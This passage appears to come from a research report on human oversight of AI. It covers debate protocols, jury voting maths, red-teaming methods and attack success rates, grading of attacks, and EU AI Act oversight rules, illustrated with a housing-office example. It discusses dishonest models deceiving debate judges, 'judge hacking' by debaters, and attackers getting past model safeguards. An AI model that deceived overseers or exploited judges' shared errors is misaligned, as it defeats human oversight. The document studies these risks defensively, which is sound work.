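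The method also assumes that both systems follow their instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine debate in a similar way. But a dishonest system in a debate still faces an opponent whose task is to expose it, while in a cooperative discussion it only has to persuade a partner that may change its position.

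## Combining several judges by vote or discussion

If one caseworker's verdict isn't reliable enough, the housing office can ask several people about the same claim. They can vote separately or discuss the claim first. Either way, the office pays several people for one verdict, which is only worthwhile if they tend to make different mistakes.

### When a vote removes errors

Suppose three caseworkers judge a refusal independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

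0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Voting raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 per cent, and seven such caseworkers would reach 71 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352,

and seven caseworkers would do worse still, at 29 per cent. A majority vote amplifies whatever the judges already tend to do.

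Voting can reduce accuracy on some types of claim even when caseworkers are right more than 50 per cent of the time on average. Suppose caseworkers are right about 70 per cent of the time on ordinary claims but only 20 per cent on claims with back pay, because few of them know the rule. If a fifth of all claims involve back pay, each caseworker is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of three raises that to about 65 per cent. Accuracy rises to 78 per cent on ordinary claims but falls from 20 to 10 per cent on claims with back pay.

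Majority voting can be a serious problem for oversight, because people often catch fewer than half of a system's mistakes, and a majority vote among them can then catch even fewer. The people in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment caught 38 per cent. If three of them voted independently, the majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time when the model was right, up from 82, but would catch only 32 per cent of its mistakes. Overall accuracy would rise from 71 to 77 per cent, so an office that looked only at overall accuracy would think the panel was the better overseer.

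### How many judges a panel is worth

Those calculations assume that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. If their errors are correlated, a panel of K judges is worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

independent judges, where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With r = 0.5, seven judges are worth 7/4 = 1.75. Even an unlimited number would be worth only two, because the formula approaches 1/r as the panel grows.

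The formula comes from averaging. If each judge's error has the same variance, the average of K errors has (1 + (K − 1) × r)/K times that variance. For n independent judges the factor would be 1/n, and setting the two factors equal gives the formula. It is exact for averages, such as the mean of several income estimates, and a rough guide for votes. It covers only variance, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

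### People who judged an AI debate

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists open questions about people who rate AI output, including whether pooling ratings helps, whether to give confident raters more weight, and whether raters should talk before they decide. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined all of these with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

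The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong choices roughly equal, removing some responses at random when necessary. This let them see both how often a procedure corrected mistaken people and how often it misled those who had been right.

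Participants then answered a narrower question and rated their confidence. In the aircraft example, they had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it did) or only funded research and gave up. Most then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single consultant. Participants then answered again, and some went on to discuss the question in a chat.

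| Correct answers | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Single judges, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Single judges, debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Judges who then talked with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Judges who then talked with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
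| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only three of the improvements are statistically significant: the one for single judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, and those for the two kinds of vote.

It is less certain that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues compared each procedure with its own starting point, and report no direct test of one against the other for human judges. After a debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after a consultancy. In a rough test using these figures, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

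The changes of mind favour debate more clearly. After a debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, compared with 16 and 18 after a consultancy. A difference this large would be unusual if the two procedures were equally good (p is about 0.03, without correcting for the number of comparisons), so debate probably corrected more mistakes than consultancy. But 53 right answers out of 92 is still not clearly better than guessing, and assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

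Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

### What the votes add

The researchers simulated the votes after the experiment by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining the answers they had given before any discussion. This is a fair way to study independent votes, since the voters need no contact with each other. But the votes reuse answers from the other conditions, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works.

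Most of the rise from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent comes from the debate rather than from voting, because it compares a vote before the debate with a vote after it. To see what voting adds, we have to compare the vote with a single judge. In the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 48 per cent of people were right before the debate and 59 per cent afterwards. Majority voting tends to lower accuracy when judges are right less than half the time and raise it when they are right more than half the time. It seems to have done both here, which makes the improvement look larger than it was for individuals. After the debate, the vote was about 4 points more accurate than a single judge, and with 72 groups that difference could easily be due to chance.

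In a confidence-weighted vote, each vote counts in proportion to how sure the voter is. Two caseworkers with confidence ratings of 40 and 45 would lose to one with a rating of 95. This rule gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, a difference far too small to show which is better. Weighting may still be worth testing, because accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent when Carro and colleagues kept only the debate judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

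Who was in the group mattered much more than how the researchers counted the votes. After debate, the majority was right in 30 of the 36 groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 15 of the 36 where most had started with the wrong one. Debate improved both kinds of group, but three people with the same misconception were still poor at correcting each other.

### What discussion adds

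In the human panels, two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes while a researcher encouraged everyone to contribute. Of the 127 participants, 6 switched to the right answer during the discussion and 7 to the wrong one, but average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed panels, each person talked with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. Participants didn't know they were talking to AI systems. Their accuracy rose by about 3 points during the discussion, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose by 5.

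Discussion may still help in other settings. Everyone in a panel had read the same debate, so few people had a fact that the others lacked. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, in which one-minute discussions in small groups led to better combined answers than independent judgments did. But the panel results don't support having caseworkers talk after a debate, and an office that does this should expect them to become more confident.

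### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, but those results are weak evidence about people. The models knew most of the answers, so the researchers told each judge to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. In most panels, all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

Forcing the judges to agree made them less accurate. In panels of three, the majority was right in 49.0 per cent of cases after the debate, but the agreed verdict was right in only 44.0 per cent. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the right belief. The scoring could account for much of the 5-point drop, because about 4 per cent of panels failed to agree and the researchers counted them as wrong. Panels that talked without having to agree stayed at about 50 per cent.

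Judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion much more often than those in the majority. Without a consensus rule, 25 per cent of minority judges did so, compared with 8 per cent of majority judges. With the rule, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. Among the copies of Claude, minority judges with the right belief gave up correct answers more often than those with the wrong belief adopted them, although that difference wasn't statistically reliable.

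When seven judges came from a mix of five models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, whereas the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, including religion and political affiliation, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. The instruction to hold a wrong belief also had less effect on the mixed judges, which may have made the mistaken ones easier to persuade. Nobody tested whether a simple vote among the mixed judges would have worked as well as discussion.

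Increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain, perhaps because judges often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this overlap in AI juries formed by asking the same model several times. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five verdicts from a Qwen3 model are worth about 1.05 independent verdicts at most, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 or 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time alone, 47.5 per cent in a jury of three and 48.2 per cent in a jury of five.

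Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting a jury's accuracy. Treating the verdicts as independent gave predictions that were typically off by 8 points on that benchmark, while allowing for the correlation reduced the typical error to less than 1 point. The second method assumes that a model's chance of being right varies from question to question. When the correlation is high, the model is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, so asking it again produces the same mistake. Juries that combined different families of models also did worse than they would have if their verdicts were independent.

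*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small models the correct answer and asked them to judge whether another model's solution was right. The best judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. Voting in juries of three, drawn from the five best judges, added only 0.06 percentage points. Three judges of that quality would have reached about 97 per cent if their mistakes were independent, so these judges must have shared most of their mistakes. In another test, three judges criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds, which lowered accuracy in every configuration.

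AI judges also tend to err in the same direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong solutions made up at least 70 per cent of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 conditions. Most of the models in these experiments are small or were outdated by late 2026. Newer judges will make fewer mistakes, but that alone won't make the remaining ones less similar.

### Errors that most judges share

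Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, wrote in a 2025 post for UK AISI that repeated sampling can overcome random human error, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, a debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. He proposed a rule that would force it to do so.

The rule is for debates about questions too large for a person to judge as a whole. The AI systems break such a question into smaller ones, and people answer some of these. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of the questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace people's answers with its own on up to a share ε of the questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only when some argument for the statement survives these replacements.

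Suppose Alice argues that the cleaner is eligible. If her argument depends on one person's reading of the employer's letter, Bob can win by replacing that reading. Alice needs separate evidence for the same conclusion, such as the employer's payroll records as well as the letter. Having ten more people read the letter wouldn't protect her if they all misunderstood it in the same way.

To stop Bob from replacing answers too freely, a frozen copy of Bob would decide which answers to reject. The protocol would then check, on a sample of questions, that the copy doesn't reject too many. Irving acknowledges that this copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

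A deeper problem is that the share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally get, but AI systems that have learned to win debates might steer them towards strange questions that nearly all come from that 1 per cent. Measuring the error rate on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but someone would still have to show that people answer those questions reliably.

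A reader of the post raised the related objection that the answers that matter for a particular dispute may be a tiny share of all answers. If questions about back pay make up 1 per cent of the housing office's questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob could replace every answer about back pay. Alice might then be unable to win the cleaner's case, even though the cleaner is eligible.

The same reader asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answer. One reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the AI systems stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would base the limit on what keeps the systems useful, which may not be what is safe.

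In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce this risk. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also predict that larger juries won't help if the members share a bias.

If judges decide independently, a majority vote makes misleading arguments less effective when they persuade a minority of judges, but more effective when they persuade most of them. An argument that has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each judge will persuade a majority of three judges 22 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 13 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, the argument will persuade a majority of three 65 per cent of the time.

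When a case is close, the rhetorical devices tested by Liu and colleagues may make a majority vote less accurate than a single judge. If an opponent's device cuts the true side's share of single verdicts from 55 to 46 per cent, it would cut its share of majority votes by three independent judges from 57 to 44 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which they say have made courtroom judges' decisions vary less. Checklists would make a panel more consistent, but not more accurate if every judge still fell for the same device.

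Shared errors would matter even more if a model were trained on a jury's verdicts. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained learned what persuaded its one judge, and a model trained with a jury could learn what persuades most of the jurors. None of the jury experiments tested this. Carro's debaters argued for statements that the researchers had chosen, so they could not search for claims that most people would get wrong.

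### What to do with one dissenting judge

If two caseworkers accept the system's answer and a third objects, a majority vote discards the objection. The office could instead look again at every answer that anyone objects to. Suppose three reviewers are each as good as the ordinary reviewer in the office's test batch, with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, and their errors are independent:

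| Office flags an answer if | Faults caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 160 | Discrimination d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone objects | 20 | 16 | 1.28 |
| At least two of three object | 20 | 4 to 5 | 1.91 |
| At least one of three objects | 35 | 43 | 1.76 |

Both panels are better than a single reviewer at telling faulty answers from sound ones. The majority rule raises fewer false alarms, while the rule that needs only one objection catches more faults. The one-objection rule also does better than the reviewer acting as a critic, who caught 28 faults and raised 48 false alarms, but it takes three times as much work. These improvements depend on the reviewers making independent errors. If all three made exactly the same errors, each rule would give the same result as one reviewer.

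In a discussion, a dissenter can persuade the majority. In 42 of the student groups choosing an airline pilot, only one member supported the best candidate at first. That member would have lost a majority vote, but 26 of the groups chose that candidate after discussion. The lone supporters had read facts that the others hadn't. In Carro's human panels, everyone had read the same debate, and discussion changed almost nothing.

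Dissenters therefore probably help more by speaking up in discussion when they know something the others don't, and more by voting independently when everyone has seen the same material. This is an inference, because no experiment has compared the two using the same dissenters. Dissenters who have the facts may also fail to persuade the group, since only 2 of 16 board groups followed the one member who was right.

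The office can get both benefits by collecting written verdicts before anyone speaks and keeping them after the discussion. If the dissenter produces the employer's letter or the rule on back pay, the others should reconsider. If the dissenter gives way without anyone having mentioned a new fact, the original objection should still go to the final reviewer.

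## Attacking the system as a red-teamer

A red-teamer can hand over a failure that others can reproduce, whereas a dissenting judge or a devil's advocate has to persuade someone. At the housing office, a red-teamer submits an invented claim with 6,000 of back pay, records the refusal, and passes on both, along with the rule that the refusal breaks. The developers can then run the same claim themselves. The result is the same whether the red-teamer distrusts the system or is just doing a job, so the insincerity that weakens assigned dissent matters much less here.

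This advantage shrinks when people disagree about what counts as a failure. Anyone can check whether an income total is correct, but deciding whether a letter insults claimants from a certain district takes judgment.

Red-teaming has four steps: choosing targets, finding failures, grading them and deciding which to fix. Bias can enter at each step. A team may look only where it expects trouble, stop at the failures that are easiest to produce, count doubtful successes, or fix only the problems that are easiest to fix. Nobody knows how many failures a system has in total, so a red-teamer usually can't calculate a hit rate, the share of those failures they found. Studies instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful.

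### Choosing what to attack

The person who writes a red team's instructions partly decides what the team will find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. To test the effect of wording, they then produced 45 versions of five real instructions for human red-teamers and used AI attackers to run 22,500 attacks on five models.

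Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1 per cent, against 18.7 without them). Switching to another type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching to another target model (1.31). Someone comparing two success rates could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety.

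The result for types of harm is better supported than the results for examples and definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the differences. The attackers were language models, and people may respond differently to the same wording.

*STAR*, an older study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), assigned targets to 225 red-teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each person received a randomly generated instruction that specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be, and a use such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a demographic group. The attacks covered the chosen groups fairly evenly, except for a few for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

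Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with two exercises that had given red-teamers more freedom, one at Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. The attacks in those exercises also clustered around certain themes, and their coverage was no broader. The themes included malicious requests and personal data, which the organisers hadn't described as their main targets. But the three exercises differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of assigning targets.

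For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowd workers to make a chatbot behave badly and gave them only a short list of possible topics. The workers could choose their own targets, but about 50 of them produced some 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, so this small group largely determined what was tested. Most workers earned a fixed amount per five conversations, which gave them a financial reason to be quick, and some reused one sentence pattern with a few words changed. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code.

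Assigning targets reduces this problem but gives more power to whoever draws up the list. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that the definition of risk reflects the values and priorities of the people in charge. If the housing office's list doesn't mention foreign payslips, the red team may never test them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known harms with open exploration. This seems sensible, although nobody has tested which mix works best.

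### Which attackers find more

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website where people try to get past the safeguards of language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Software checked whether each attempt succeeded, so opinions about harm didn't affect the result. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved the challenge 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand.

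This is weak evidence that automation itself made the difference, because users chose their own approach and those who can write attack software are probably more skilled. The researchers also counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so their measure of automation partly reflects persistence. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible. They found that people working by hand were sometimes much faster on challenges that called for creative reasoning, and they recommend that people devise the strategy and software carry it out.

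Automated attackers still depend on human choices. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an automated attacker that used invented expert personas succeeded in 16 per cent of its attacks, about 45 per cent more often than the method without personas. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles in fields where none exist yet. At the housing office, software could generate thousands of claims with back pay once a person has thought to include it.

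No trial seems to have given experts and crowd workers the same task. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six well-known exercises and found that crowds tended to pick risks where they could succeed easily, while experts explored different risks in more detail. But crowd participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. Anthropic's staff also found a type of attack missing from the crowd's data. They knew the models well and weren't paid per conversation, so it isn't clear whether expertise, time or incentives made the difference.

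People who have experienced a harm may know where to look for it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea because they attended universities outside Seoul. In 45-minute sessions, participants tried to make chatbots express this prejudice, drawing on their own lives. One private tutor based an attack on how parents might talk about a tutor from such a university. Participants counted 52 of their 82 attempts as successes, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

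These numbers can't show that experience helped, because participants graded their own attacks and no outsiders did the same task. STAR had members of the targeted group carry out half the attacks on each group and outsiders carry out the other half, and found no significant difference in their success rates. Insiders may still find subtler or different failures, which a success rate doesn't measure.

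The work also sharply increased distress among Kim and colleagues' participants and lowered their opinion of how others value their group, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Even so, 14 wanted more time to continue. Anthropic's crowd workers mostly enjoyed their task, perhaps because they could choose topics they felt able to tolerate. An office that asks claimants to test the system for prejudice against people like them should offer the same choice.

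### Who decides that an attack worked

A failure that a red-teamer finds is only as convincing as the grading behind it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that only 5 of 76 papers on red-teaming developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers from two models under attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the grader and the model.

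| Share of attacks counted as successful | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human grader | 4.2% | 5.0% |

One automated grader made Llama-3 look safer and the other made it look more dangerous, although the first gap could be due to chance. Some of the disagreement was error, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb, and some was about what counts as a successful attack. If a model responds to a request for fake news with a story too absurd to believe, it has complied but probably harmed no one. The human labels came from one researcher using one written standard, so they are a reference point rather than the truth.

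People also disagree with each other. Anthropic had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks. The reviewers and the original attacker scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the score to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. Attackers seem to have judged their own work a little differently from the reviewers. They may want an attempt to count, or knowing what they were trying to produce may help them notice harm that a reader misses. The figures don't show who was right, but they are a reason to have someone else grade each finding and to record the attacker's view separately.

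Graders agree more when they judge concrete events. For *AgentTriage* (2026), two people independently labelled 126 security cases involving AI agents, without seeing the diagnoses they would later help to check. Their agreement score was 0.79 on the outcome and 0.74 on which defence had mattered most. A third person settled the 17.5 per cent of cases where they disagreed on any label. The comparison with Anthropic's results is rough because the cases and labels differ, but it is consistent with the difference between judging an income sum and judging an insulting letter.

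Graders should also work without seeing an automated verdict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person who couldn't see the automated labels counted 494 of 618 answers as breaches of the safeguards, while the automated graders counted 402. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), graders also couldn't see which AI system had produced each result, so they couldn't favour one developer.

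The choice of graders may matter more than the choice of attackers. In STAR, members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of conversations, while outsiders judged so in 39 per cent. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, which doesn't fit the table's separate results for hate speech and stereotypes.) The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50 against 41 per cent, but not for stereotypes.

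A higher rate of objections could just mean a lower threshold for objecting, but insiders and outsiders also seemed to notice different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to stereotypes that sound like compliments, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. This suggests a mixed group of graders would catch more kinds of failure. Without agreed correct answers, though, nobody can calculate whether insiders are better at telling objectionable responses from acceptable ones.

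Judging technical harms requires specialist knowledge. Anthropic's researchers weren't sure that crowd workers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart. Microsoft's red team brought in specialists to assess content that neither its own members nor a language model could (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

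When graders disagree, they can talk until they reach a consensus, as in *Who Pays the Price?*, or a third person can decide. STAR asked two graders for written reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. This third person usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. No study has compared the two methods on the same cases. But discussion made people in Carro's panels more confident without making them more accurate, and a forced consensus hides objections, so written reasons and a third rating seem better.

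### Why successful attacks don't show how common failures are

Suppose a red-teamer submits 50 invented claims with back pay and the system gets 40 wrong. The attack success rate is 80 per cent. If 2 per cent of real claims involve back pay and the system makes no other mistakes, it gets

0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016,

or 1.6 per cent, of real claims wrong. The red-teamer found so many failures by looking where they were. The count can also be too low, because a red team that never tries foreign payslips will report no failures there.

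The number of tries matters as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of an attack that works 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of working at least once in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent, but the first could pick its best result from 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one. Repeated attempts had the same effect in Crucible's data, where fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they took on.

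Errors in grading distort the rate further. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, on average,

measured success rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate),

where the hit rate and false alarm rate are the grader's. Take two systems that both fail under half of all attacks. On the first system's answers, the grader catches 76 per cent of real failures and wrongly counts 16 per cent of harmless answers. On the second's, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, so the second system looks more dangerous when the two are equally safe.

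Some attacks use requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had used to test for banned political activity, a category in which the study reported a success rate above 80 per cent. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

The housing office would have to check a random sample of real claims to estimate how often claimants get a wrong answer. The checkers can use a red team's findings to decide what to look for, but those findings can't replace the sample.

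### The charge of security theater

In the best-known criticism of red-teaming, a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. All six exercises in the review found problems, but none led the developer to withhold its model. Developers said so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes were adequate. Feffer and colleagues add that internal teams may have a conflict of interest when the right response would hurt their employer, while external teams often lack the power to insist on that response.

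The same review contains the best argument against dismissing red-teaming. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A developer that releases a model after finding problems may have fixed the worst of them first, so the release doesn't prove that the red-teaming was for show.

Microsoft's practitioners partly agree with the critics. By October 2024, their red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that nobody can make an AI system completely secure, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive through repeated rounds of attack and repair. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. In one case, an outdated component in a video-processing application could have given attackers access to internal resources. The developers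 updated the component and isolated it from the network.

This case is the only one of the account's five case studies that reports a fix. The others, which include gender bias in generated images and a chatbot's replies to people in distress, describe only the problem or how the team tested for it. The account shows that red-teaming can lead to repairs, but not how often. It may also suggest that problems with a known remedy and a simple test of success, such as an outdated component, are more likely to get fixed than problems with neither, such as biased images. However, five cases chosen by the company itself are too few to establish that pattern.

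Anthropic recorded in more detail what happened to its red team's findings. The researchers used the crowd's judgments of which answers were more harmful to build two safer kinds of chatbot, then had people attack those too. One kind became harder to attack as the models grew larger, which didn't happen with chatbots that lacked this training. The other, which generated 16 answers and showed only the least harmful ones, was the hardest to attack overall, but often because its answers were evasive. Similarly, a housing system that refused to process any claim with back pay would pass the red team's test but still leave the cleaner without rent support.

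STAR provides some evidence about what red teams miss. Its researchers sorted conversations from three red-teaming exercises by theme, together with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Adding up the three exercises gives this comparison for some of the themes:

| Theme | Red-team conversations (11,626) | Conversations flagged by users (3,165) |
|---|---|---|
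| Advice and recommendations | 88 (0.8%) | 954 (30%) |
| Software and image analysis | 12 (0.1%) | 426 (13%) |
| Help with malicious acts | 871 (7.5%) | 13 (0.4%) |

The red teams rarely tested the subjects that users complained about most. This was partly deliberate, because the exercises concentrated on serious harms. STAR's red-teamers also couldn't upload files, which ordinary users can sometimes do. In addition, the themes describe what a conversation was about, not what went wrong in it. User reports miss problems too, because someone who gets help with a crime is unlikely to flag the answer. Since each source can reveal problems the other misses, the housing office should read claimants' complaints before it chooses the red team's next targets.

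The criticism that red-teaming is theater is justified when an organisation offers it as proof that a system is safe. The criticism is much weaker when red-teaming is used to find failures and someone has the duty and the means to repair them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes a similar position, calling red-teaming a small part of a more complete set of tools. At the housing office, each failure should have a named person responsible for the repair. After the repair, the red team should rerun the original claims and test new ones of the same type, because the developers may have corrected only the examples they saw. It should also rerun some ordinary claims that the system used to get right, since a repair can introduce new mistakes.

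## Signing off on the result

A red team's finding helps the cleaner only if someone with the power to change the outcome acts on it. At the housing office, that is the final reviewer. At an AI company, it may be a committee that decides whether to release a model. The final reviewer is the last person who can catch a mistake, but a signature doesn't show whether anyone checked the result.

### What a reviewer needs

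To have an effect, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and freedom from penalty. Any of these can be missing while the paperwork is complete:

| The reviewer needs | The paperwork shows | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer opened the claim | The employer's letter is in another system |
| Time | Every claim has a reviewer | Each reviewer has 100 claims a day |
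| Competence | The reviewer took a course on the software | The course left out the rule on back pay |
| Authority | The screen has an "overrule" button | The team leader reverses most overrides |
| Freedom from penalty | The staff handbook welcomes objections | The office ranks staff by claims closed |

Suppose a reviewer has to sign 100 claims in seven and a half hours, or four and a half minutes each. If overruling the system requires a written justification that takes half an hour, five overrides take a third of the day and leave about three minutes for each of the other 95 claims. Even a conscientious reviewer will start to sign doubtful refusals. Beck and colleagues found a milder form of this effect, in which people objected less often if they had to supply the correct figure.

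A FedScoop commentary warns that a reviewer can technically satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without being in a position to challenge the system. EDPS lists three mistaken assumptions behind such arrangements: that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have "fitting intentions". Intentions are the hardest of these to check from a file, because a reviewer may understand a claim and still prefer one kind of claimant.

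AI agents carry out tasks on their own, so a signature at the end can come too late. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it, which means setting its task, limits and permissions before it starts. An audit can reconstruct how an agent came to delete a file, but only after the file is gone. Deciding an agent's permissions may therefore matter more than approving its result.

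### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule or ignore that output in any situation, and stop the system safely.

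The article requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system (automation bias), but it doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness reduces mistakes. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and still became more confident in its wrong answers. The article also doesn't mention the overseer's own prejudices.

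Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two people like the office's ordinary reviewer made independent errors, together they would stop 30 of 40 wrong matches, compared with 20 for one reviewer. They would also delay about 30 of 160 correct matches, up from 16. The benefit depends on the two people checking separately, since a second person who sees the first one's approval may simply repeat it.

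Organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the person assigned has ever overruled the system.

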